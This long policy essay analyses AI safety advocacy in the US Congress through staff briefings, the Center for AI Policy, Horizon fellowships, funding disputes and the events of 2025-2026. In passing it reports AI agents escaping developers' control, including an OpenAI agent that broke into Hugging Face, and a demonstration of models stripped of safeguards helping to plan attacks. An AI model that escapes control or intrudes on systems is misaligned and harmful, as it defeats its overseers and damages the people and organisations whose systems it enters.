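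He sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, and was impressed by how many replied. Most of those he met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. He would mention the security risks of advanced AI and some ideas for regulating it, then stop for questions. Staffers asked about extinction, deepfakes, how to regulate without losing to China, and what a large language model was.

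Orpheus had expected congressional staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Few did, and some were already worried. But they rarely concluded that their own office should do anything, and many were glad that somebody else was thinking about it. About one office in ten was considering writing its own bill or taking a leading part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation, and he thinks finding them was most of the trip's value. That is a small result, although it took only one person's time for two months.

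Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation. He had a paper of more than 20 pages, and says he should have brought a draft bill and a one-page summary. He also regrets putting loss of control in a long list of dangers, where it was easy to miss.

He later revised his advice again. In 2023 it was useful to tell staffers that AI mattered for national security, but they soon knew that. He came to recommend explaining specific dangers, above all misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He also wanted advocates to explain why Washington's usual answer to a dangerous technology, developing it before an adversary does, would fail here. Being first does not protect against a system its makers cannot control. A staffer who has heard only that AI is vital to national security could reasonably decide that American companies should build it faster, so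 that message may have worked against the advocates who used it.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy turned these meetings into a full-time operation. It wrote a model bill for Congress that would require licences and independent audits for the most powerful AI systems and give the government emergency powers. Because such a bill had little chance of passing soon, the Center also published a yearly plan of smaller measures. The 2025 plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity, and planning for the most advanced models.

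By its own count, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, which is about four a week but fewer than one for each of the 535 members' offices. Its executive director estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single meeting could take up all of that time. The Center also gave eight group briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers, and held happy hours where staffers could meet researchers. At a "demo day", AI safety teams demonstrated some of the dangers on a screen to staffers and to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois.

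The Center's best evidence of influence is that congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. One edit expanded the powers of a safety office, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. Persuading an office to change its own bill shows more influence than getting a signature, but the edits will affect AI companies only if the bills pass. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases.

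The case of Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, is harder to judge. He pledged to make AI safety a priority, and the Center endorsed him for election. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies with pointed questions about their security commitments. His letter echoed wording from the Center's candidate questionnaire, which suggests that his office had used the Center's material, but a candidate willing to make the pledge might have written a similar letter anyway. The Center's own staff admitted that they did not really know what effect their work had.

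The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Some people who knew the funders blamed the Center itself, which had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Its defenders blame the funders for holding advocacy to a much higher standard than research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor to many AI safety groups, supported the Center several times, but most large funders did not.

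Caution about advocacy is reasonable, because a clumsy campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals, while a poor research paper mostly wastes its author's time. The Center tried to reduce the risk of partisanship by meeting offices of both parties. Funders also worried that one group's meeting would take away another group's chance to get one. This worry is more justified if staffers really have only half an hour a year to spare, though Foster attended other AI safety events after the demo day.

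### Three researchers for each advocate

Shortly before the closure, the Center's director tried to count how many people did this kind of work. He sorted the staff of organisations working on AI governance in the United States by job title, using the organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He arrived at the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

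The director left out government employees, technical researchers, most academics and his own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs. Counting all ten staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, so leaving them out matters little. Classifying people by job title is a bigger weakness, since many researchers also talk to officials. To allow for this, he assumed that each researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional, which brings the ratio to a little under three. He kept the list of names semi-private, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people.

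He concluded that many researchers should become advocates. This assumes that the policies have already been worked out, but the staffers who asked Orpheus for a bill needed someone to have decided what it should contain, and the Center itself was short of technical knowledge. The director's better point is that much of the research never mentions a particular law, so staffers can't use it. Whatever the right ratio of researchers to advocates is, his count does show that very few people were doing this work. He found fewer than 60 in the whole country, including some in communications jobs that involve no meetings with Congress.

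### From mid-2025 to the spring of 2026

ControlAI began briefing Congress at about the time the Center closed. Connor Leahy leads its work in the United States. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025, but this figure combines members with their aides, so it doesn't show how many legislators were briefed. ControlAI gives them the same message it gives British MPs. It refuses to support measures, such as a moratorium on data centres, that do not address the danger of extinction, and so gives up some easy allies. It has also helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials.

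By then, members were also hearing about loss of control in public. On 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control (U.S. Congress, 2025). He then warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without people.

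One witness, Mark Beall, was a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, which had lobbied Congress since early 2024. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked him whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of such a system. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Both exchanges appear in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the surprises that could follow if AI systems took over AI research, a question the blogger thezvi noted with approval in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

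A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on 16 April 2026 with company executives, academics and Beall. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members of both parties raising different fears. One worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about pornographic fakes, and a third about military AI refusing to kill on moral grounds. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but that he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time.

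Many members at the roundtable brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said it would release only to selected customers because it could break into computer systems. That announcement had probably influenced the mood of the discussion as much as any advocate had.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave briefings that spring, in separate classified sessions for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In another session, committee members saw how AI models stripped of their safeguards could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" afterward and asked for guardrails. A demonstration like this has an advantage over an argument about superintelligence because the audience doesn't have to trust the speaker. But it can only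 show a danger that already exists, and Pfluger was reacting to misuse.

### How many members take AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and a second to score how seriously each member took AGI. It found that roughly 20 members, fewer than one in 25, took it seriously, with no partisan divide among them. The author calls the exercise subjective and noisy, and a reader soon noticed that some members known for their concern were missing.

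Members can take AGI seriously without fearing it. The Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie are on the list because they worry about losing a race to China, and neither discusses extinction. An advocate who wants to slow development may find such a member harder to win over than one who has never heard of AGI.

By a higher count, 40 members have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number has been doubling about every 5.5 months. At that pace, all 535 members would have discussed the subject publicly in less than two years. The count's origin is unclear, so readers can't check which statements it includes or what period it covers. A count of public remarks will also rise whenever AI is in the news, whether or not anyone has briefed the speakers.

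Some members needed no briefing. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence was potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He later held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, at a hearing and recommended it. Some people who had worked on AI risk for years were astonished to learn of him. They had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody had looked for a congressman who already agreed.

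### The summer and September of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into Hugging Face. Alex Sobel later cited the incident in Britain. Two days after the disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, and let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits at the same time.

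Common Dreams reports that Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had escaped control. On 3 September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He had just left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. Two of his former colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

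Within three days, dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, talked on daytime television about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*). Rozen, a Reuters journalist, noted that this warning drew a broader response than earlier ones from AI company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom take a forceful part in debates about AI.

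Sanders invited all senators to a private briefing on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The invitation, quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, referred to Coxon's post and the attention AI had received in recent weeks. The event created the demand for this briefing, whereas advocates usually hope a briefing will prepare officials for an event. If well-briefed senators are later found to have acted on AI, that alone won't show whether the briefing or their interest in acting came first.

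The most popular institutional idea was a select committee, a panel that Congress sets up for one subject. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one in the Senate, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. According to Gallego's office, he wanted his committee to hold hearings on national security and to study jobs, children's safety and energy.

The people who controlled the timetable did much less. The House had four working days left before a six-week election recess. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was in the minority and could not schedule a vote. He had not decided whether to support a select committee, but ABC News' *House Democratic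 Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that on 13 September he called for "decisive action" to slow AI development.

Some Democrats were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. García Martínez found the opposite in Britain, where parliamentarians signed despite the word "extinction". One difference may be that she spoke to people who had chosen to meet her, while the House Democrat was describing visitors in general.

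The same Democrat supported a select committee anyway, because it would spare the member's staff from having to learn about AI. Members can vote for what advocates want while rejecting their central argument, so a list of supporters doesn't show who accepts that argument.

### After the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the investigations that members say they will pursue. These cover surveillance, chip exports and data centres as well as AI companies, so even members who want to investigate the industry will have limited time for safety.

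AI safety also came up in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter on 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the winner should have a plan for regulating AI from the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a select committee and independent evaluation of AI systems. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

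Van Hollen answered within days with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He evidently thought that a position on AI safety would help him win colleagues' votes. The plan is still a campaign promise, and he may lose.

In the House, Moran joined the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer in launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is a voluntary group with no power over bills. Whitesides said this one opposes both a ban and inaction. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican from Kentucky, expects little from any of this. He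 says Congress will not "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies fund politicians' campaigns.

By early December Congress had passed none of the new proposals. Almost every outcome since July had been a public stance or a bill awaiting a vote.

### Whether shocks or briefings did the work

The timing suggests that sudden events move Congress more than briefings do. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings in two years and could point to three edited drafts. Dozens of members, including some who rarely talk about AI, responded to a single post by Coxon within three days. No group could have briefed that many offices in that time, and none claims to have done so. The Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Even the advocates who spoke to the Senate got the chance because of what had just happened.

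Pressure from voters could explain part of the change, even without briefings or Coxon. More than half of those who voted in the midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. However, the question combined the two, and a voter angry about electricity bills may never have heard of loss of control. Hickenlooper's letter addresses both concerns. It would have covered energy costs and farmers' water anyway, but few constituents were asking for a ban on recursive self-improvement, so that idea must have reached his office some other way. It may not have come from a private briefing, since researchers and company heads were discussing the danger publicly by then.

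The case for earlier engagement rests on who responded and what they proposed. Moran asked about automated AI research 13 months before he put his name to the Kill Switch Act, and later helped found the caucus. Lieu, who studied computer science, was on a House Democratic panel preparing AI policy before the summer's incidents, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models. He then cited the disclosure as proof that he was right.

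After the same few weeks of news, Sanders wanted a ban, Warner wanted testing, and Moran warned against haste because "we need AI to flourish". Since the news was the same, their earlier views seem to have determined how each of them interpreted it.

But earlier engagement includes more than briefings by advocates. Sherman took up the subject on his own, and Lieu's education may matter more than any meeting. A fellow or a dedicated AI staffer in the office could have done the preparation. Private discussion also does not reliably lead to law. In 2023 Schumer, then the majority leader, ran much of the Senate's work on AI through closed meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg opposed that choice at the time and now call it a consequential mistake. Three years later Hickenlooper was still complaining that the Senate was too slow.

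Shocks probably led so many members to speak in September, and earlier interest probably explains why a few of them had a bill. How much of that interest advocates created is unknown. The Center's supporters always said its relationships would be useful at a critical moment, which political scientists call a policy window, but the Center had been closed for about a year when that moment came.

That accident could help answer the question. The Center's meeting records would show which offices it had briefed by 2025, and it could not have influenced them afterwards. A researcher could compare those offices with similar ones it never met, matching them by party, committee and what the member had said about AI before the first meeting. The researcher would record how soon each member spoke after 21 July and 8 September, whether they mentioned loss of control or only jobs and energy, and whether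 they sponsored a bill. If the briefings mattered, the briefed offices should have acted sooner, or at least proposed something more specific. The two groups should look much the same if members were responding only to the shocks.

Offices that accept meetings are more interested from the start, and matching will not remove all of that difference. A stricter test would compare offices that kept the staffer the Center briefed with offices that lost theirs. Staffers mostly leave for reasons unrelated to AI, so if the offices that kept theirs responded faster, the briefing is a likely cause. Members of the China committee are also useful to study, because they heard Beall's testimony in 2025 as part of their job, not because they had accepted an advocate's invitation.

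The wording of bills would add a different kind of evidence. If a clause in a 2026 bill matched the Center's model legislation and appeared in no earlier bill, news coverage would be a poor explanation for it. Before it closed, the Center compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to try again. If a dated list of its 406 meetings survives, someone could begin the comparison now.

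## Placing fellows in congressional offices and agencies

A policy fellowship puts someone with technical knowledge in a congressional office or agency full time, often for a year or two, whereas a briefing lasts half an hour before the staffer returns to other subjects. An outside organisation usually pays the fellow's salary. The main example in AI policy is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. TechCongress places fellows only in Congress.

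### From application to desk

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, got the idea while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Some candidates knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

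It takes about a year to go from application to placement. Candidates for the 2026 fellowship had to apply by late August 2025. They answered written questions, sat interviews and did paid work tests, according to Horizon's advertisement on the jobs site Rise. Those selected trained part-time and online from January to March. Zwetsloot described an earlier version of this course as roughly ten weeks on how policy is made, who is involved and how to write for policymakers, with guest speakers from the policy world.

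Horizon then matched fellows with hosts in April and May, introducing each fellow to possible hosts on one of three tracks: executive agencies, congressional offices and committees, or think tanks. Fellows and hosts interview each other, and either can decline. Most fellows get several offers, and Horizon says it has placed every fellow so far (Opportunity Desk, 2025). Fellows typically start work in the summer.

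Horizon pays the salary and benefits once the placement begins. For 2026 it offered $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. A good AI engineer could earn far more in industry. Zwetsloot keeps the pay modest partly because he wants people who will still be willing to work for the government when Horizon stops paying them.

The host office supervises the fellow, and they decide together what the work will be. Horizon checks in occasionally with career advice and later helps fellows look for permanent jobs. Early fellows studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia, and how to audit AI tools for equity. One helped run the health department's programme of free masks and home Covid tests. A Horizon fellow may therefore spend the whole placement on work unrelated to severe risks from AI.

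The same is true at TechCongress. Its 2026 cohort, the sixteenth, has 15 fellows, who took an orientation course on Congress before joining their offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists what each one does. Eight work for Democrats, six work for Republicans, and one is helping the House Appropriations Committee to modernise. Nine cover AI, mostly alongside subjects like data privacy, energy or the future of work. Loss of control does not appear in any of the descriptions, although "AI governance" could include it.

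One of the 15 fellows works for Mark Warner, the senator who wanted the National Security Agency to test powerful models. This fellow's listed subjects are AI and the future of work, government performance, and ways for staffers to use AI in their own research, so there is little reason to credit the fellow with that proposal. Comparing a list of the offices that have fellows with a list of the members who act on AI risk would produce many false matches like this one.

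### How many stay

In its review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), Horizon wrote that its programmes had enabled over 150 people to move into emerging technology policy in three years. That total covers its workshops and career advice as well as its fellowship, which is smaller. The 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, the largest until then, and that summer Horizon counted just over 85 fellows and alumni in total.

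More than 90 per cent of Horizon fellowship alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to the call for applications reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). Some work at the State Department and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. An earlier Founders Pledge evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100 per cent when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people.

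These are high rates for a career change, but they include people who do not work for the government. "Policy" includes think tanks, so a fellow who moves from one think tank to another counts as a success. Horizon also selects people who want to stay in policy. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, which is better evidence that the fellowship affects careers. But they were speaking to a possible funder of a programme they had benefited from, and Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect with confidence.

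Retention rates don't measure whether fellows influence decisions. Someone who spends five years at the Commerce Department counts the same whether they rewrote a rule on chip exports or took minutes. Retention is not on the ladder of outcomes because it describes the fellow's career, not what the fellow's superiors believe or do. It is mainly useful to funders as a warning sign, since a fellowship whose alumni all left for industry would probably not be changing much policy.

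Horizon's matching process could be used to study how fellows affect their host offices' work on AI. Most fellows receive several offers, so every year some offices lose the fellow they wanted to another host. These offices were just as keen to have help with technology, which makes them a much fairer comparison than offices that never asked for a fellow. A researcher could follow both groups for two years and compare their bills, amendments and questions on AI. Offices that lost one fellow but found another would have to be analysed separately. The study would also have to pool several cohorts, because Horizon places fewer than 30 fellows a year with very different hosts, but it presumably still has the records.

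### Who pays, and what the money buys

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October 2023, drew national attention to the fellows. It reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. It described them as part of a network pushing officials to put an "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of more immediate harms and to the benefit of leading AI companies. Fortune (2023) summarised this as an organisation "covertly wielding influence".

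Open Philanthropy incubated the Horizon fellowship, because Zwetsloot had never run a non-profit, and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. It had also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

Horizon has found other donors since. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures' grant is about two-fifths of that. Several million dollars more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people in technology. Outsiders cannot easily identify these donors, so the filings do not establish how much Horizon depends on people with a stake in AI.

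Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees a clear conflict of interest. He says the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they could write the laws that govern it. This fits Moskovitz only loosely. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, but he also funded people who wanted stricter rules for AI companies. Stretton's concern still applies when the donor isn't a company, because a member of Congress who accepts free staff from anyone may come to rely on an organisation that voters did not choose.

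Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the work entirely to the host. It also turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. But donors may not need to make demands, because they can expect a programme for people interested in advanced AI to attract many who already worry about it. Horizon can follow all its rules and still place a larger share of worried people than a random draw of engineers would contain.

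The best evidence of a shared agenda concerns export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and have the support of many effective altruists. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls. One did work "supporting export controls" for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to continue in government.

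A third fellow worked for Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. While hosting the fellow, his office wrote letters with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped to write it, though that is possible, since staffers draft bills. But national security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, so Banks may have asked for a fellow because he already wanted such a bill.

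The same article reports nine congressional placements with Republicans and six with Democrats, which is some evidence against a partisan purpose. A person close to Horizon also said that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. This much disagreement would be less likely in a disciplined network.

### Cruz's letters and the documents of 2026

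In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This 1970 law lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits and lets outside organisations pay the salaries of some executive branch officials, as Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) explains.

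Senator Cruz became suspicious because agencies seemed to have hired too few people for the AI work they had completed. President Biden's executive order on AI had given them so much to do that they would need hundreds of new employees. In April 2024 the White House announced that they had finished every action due by then, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* sets out his question of whether temporary staff on outside salaries had made up the difference. They may have, but existing employees could also have done much of the work.

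The letters were requests for information and contained no independent proof. The one to the National Science Foundation cites Politico's report in a footnote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), so the letter and the report are not two separate sources for the accusation. In September Cruz also wrote to Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, to ask about RAND's part in drafting the executive order and for the names of any staff who had worked for the government (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024).

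Cruz has a fair point about accountability, but he has also complained that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, and fellowships exist because of that lack of knowledge. An office that removed its fellows without hiring anyone else would depend more on lobbyists, who also provide free expertise.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) adds detail from documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It describes how Matheny, then a senior White House official, brought in Ben Buchanan under the same personnel law. Matheny had founded CSET, and Buchanan ran its project on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Buchanan went on to help design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Early in 2025, Anthropic urged the new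 Trump administration to keep the controls.

Neither man was a Horizon fellow, although Zwetsloot had worked at CSET and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The documents are good evidence of how people in one small circle hired each other. They also weaken the case against the donors, because they show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary but the federal government reimbursed it each month. On this evidence, taxpayers rather than Moskovitz paid for Buchanan's time in the White House.

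The evidence that these connections influenced policy is much weaker. Anthropic wrote its letter after the Biden administration had ended, and a company's approval of an existing policy does not show that it caused the policy. Donors also often support people who already agree with them, as the article itself acknowledges. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The published account contains no instruction from a donor and no official who changed position after taking the money, and showing that the money changed a decision would require one or the other.

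Matheny supplied stronger evidence of influence in October 2023, when he told a meeting at RAND that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action. If he was right, the influence came from research, and officials did not need a fellow to use it.

### The opposite complaint

Some people in the AI safety community think their colleagues in Washington have been far too quiet. They say most of those who went there aimed to be useful to the government and gain influence, so that they could steer the debate about extinction later. They also say hardly any had a job that involved working out which policies would reduce the danger. One critic, who admits some doubt, counts this among the community's worst mistakes.

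Some fellows may promote fears of an AI apocalypse, as Politico described, while others never mention it. The published descriptions of their work fit the second group better, since they are mostly about export controls, privacy, energy and biotechnology, with little about AI escaping human control. This is what one should expect if Horizon is telling the truth about hosts directing the work. It also means that the safety community gets less for its money as fellows serve their hosts more faithfully.

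Defenders of the quiet approach reply that a government rarely has a post for thinking about extinction, and that a junior employee cannot create one. They argue that someone who already works on a related subject and knows the right people can move quickly when an agency starts to take AI seriously. This is plausible, and AI risk did become a mainstream subject in 2026. But the approach works only for people who have kept thinking about what the government should do, and someone who avoids a subject for years can easily lose the habit of raising it. The defence is also hard to disprove, because defenders can explain any lack of results by saying that the right moment has not come.

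A different kind of fellowship avoids the problem by paying people to write proposals. The Federation of American Scientists runs one on AI safety, and 3,700 people applied for the 2026 cohort, according to the organization's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Its fellows work on questions such as how the government should evaluate advanced models before using them. They can state their concerns openly, but must then persuade an official to take up their ideas.

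### Effective altruism as a liability

In mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's warning alarmed Congress, the Trump administration criticised effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted to burden American companies with regulation. The president dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax (Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military with "sanctimonious rhetoric" (Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

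The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and also mentioned shrimp welfare, veganism, abortion and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's most famous donor. The adviser named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the people who had built the network (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

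Both Amodeis had already said that they were not effective altruists. The memo relied on other links, such as a philanthropy concerned with AI safety that Daniela Amodei's husband once led. An official could face the same treatment over a former employer, a grant or a spouse. The federal ethics rules are far more careful, because they depend on active participation rather than such links.

None of these attacks, including the memo, bars anyone from a post by itself. The risk is greatest for political appointees, whom the White House can remove at will. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the government's small centre for testing AI models, but in April the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. A department official said only that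 it had decided to go in another direction and thanked him for his willingness to serve (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The reported objection was to Anthropic, not effective altruism, but the September memo links the two.

His successor resigned after a few months. By November, the Associated Press found, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to the White House (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Anyone who had spent years preparing to influence AI policy from such a post would have had much less influence there when public interest was highest.

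Career civil servants are harder to dismiss, but a suspicious superior can still keep them away from AI policy. Fellows have the least security because their posts are temporary and a nervous host can decline to renew them. Horizon's fellows also cannot deny the connection to effective altruism, because the organisation's early funding is public knowledge. Even a fellow who has never met an effective altruist is paid by an organisation that the movement's largest funder launched. The Republican offices that have hosted Horizon fellows now have a reason to hesitate before taking another.

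Concern about AI remains widespread despite the attacks. Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after they began, in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Democrats and technology investors dislike effective altruism too, and one Democratic donor with money in an AI company called the movement's beliefs "crazy". An official can therefore still express concern about AI in public, and will find it easier without a visible link to the movement.

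### A congressman hires his own

In October 2026 Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, advertised for an AI specialist to join his personal staff in the new Congress. The job title is fellow, but Moran recruits and employs the person himself, so he gets the expertise without an outside organization paying the salary. It seems to be the first such job in the House devoted entirely to AI, according to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*.

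In other offices, a staffer handles AI along with other subjects. Committee staff provide most of the technical knowledge, in briefings that each member's own aides interpret. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that would write a major AI law. He sits on the select committee on China, which has staff who know technology, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. The majority party also hires most committee experts, and from January that will be the Democrats, but Moran will still have his own specialist.

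Critics of Horizon could hardly object to this arrangement, because the person advising Moran will answer to him alone. Zwetsloot might not object either, since he said in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that the government needed permanent expertise of its own. But only a member who already cares about AI will give it a staff position. An outside fellowship can place a knowledgeable person in an office that is merely curious, where that person might change more.

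Moran's decision is also better evidence of changed priorities than hosting a fellow would be. A member's office has few positions, so giving one to AI leaves one fewer for other subjects, whereas a fellow from Horizon takes up little more than a desk. Job advertisements are therefore a reasonable way for advocates to learn which offices have come to take AI seriously. Others in the House are expected to do the same as Moran.

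### Whether fellowships recruit

Fellowships do not recruit the officials who host them. A senator who takes a fellow keeps the same job, party and friends, and can end the placement. The fellow's life does change, because he or she joins a network of alumni and advisers in Washington and may leave a laboratory or company to go there. Horizon openly recruits fellows, but into careers in public service rather than to a cause.

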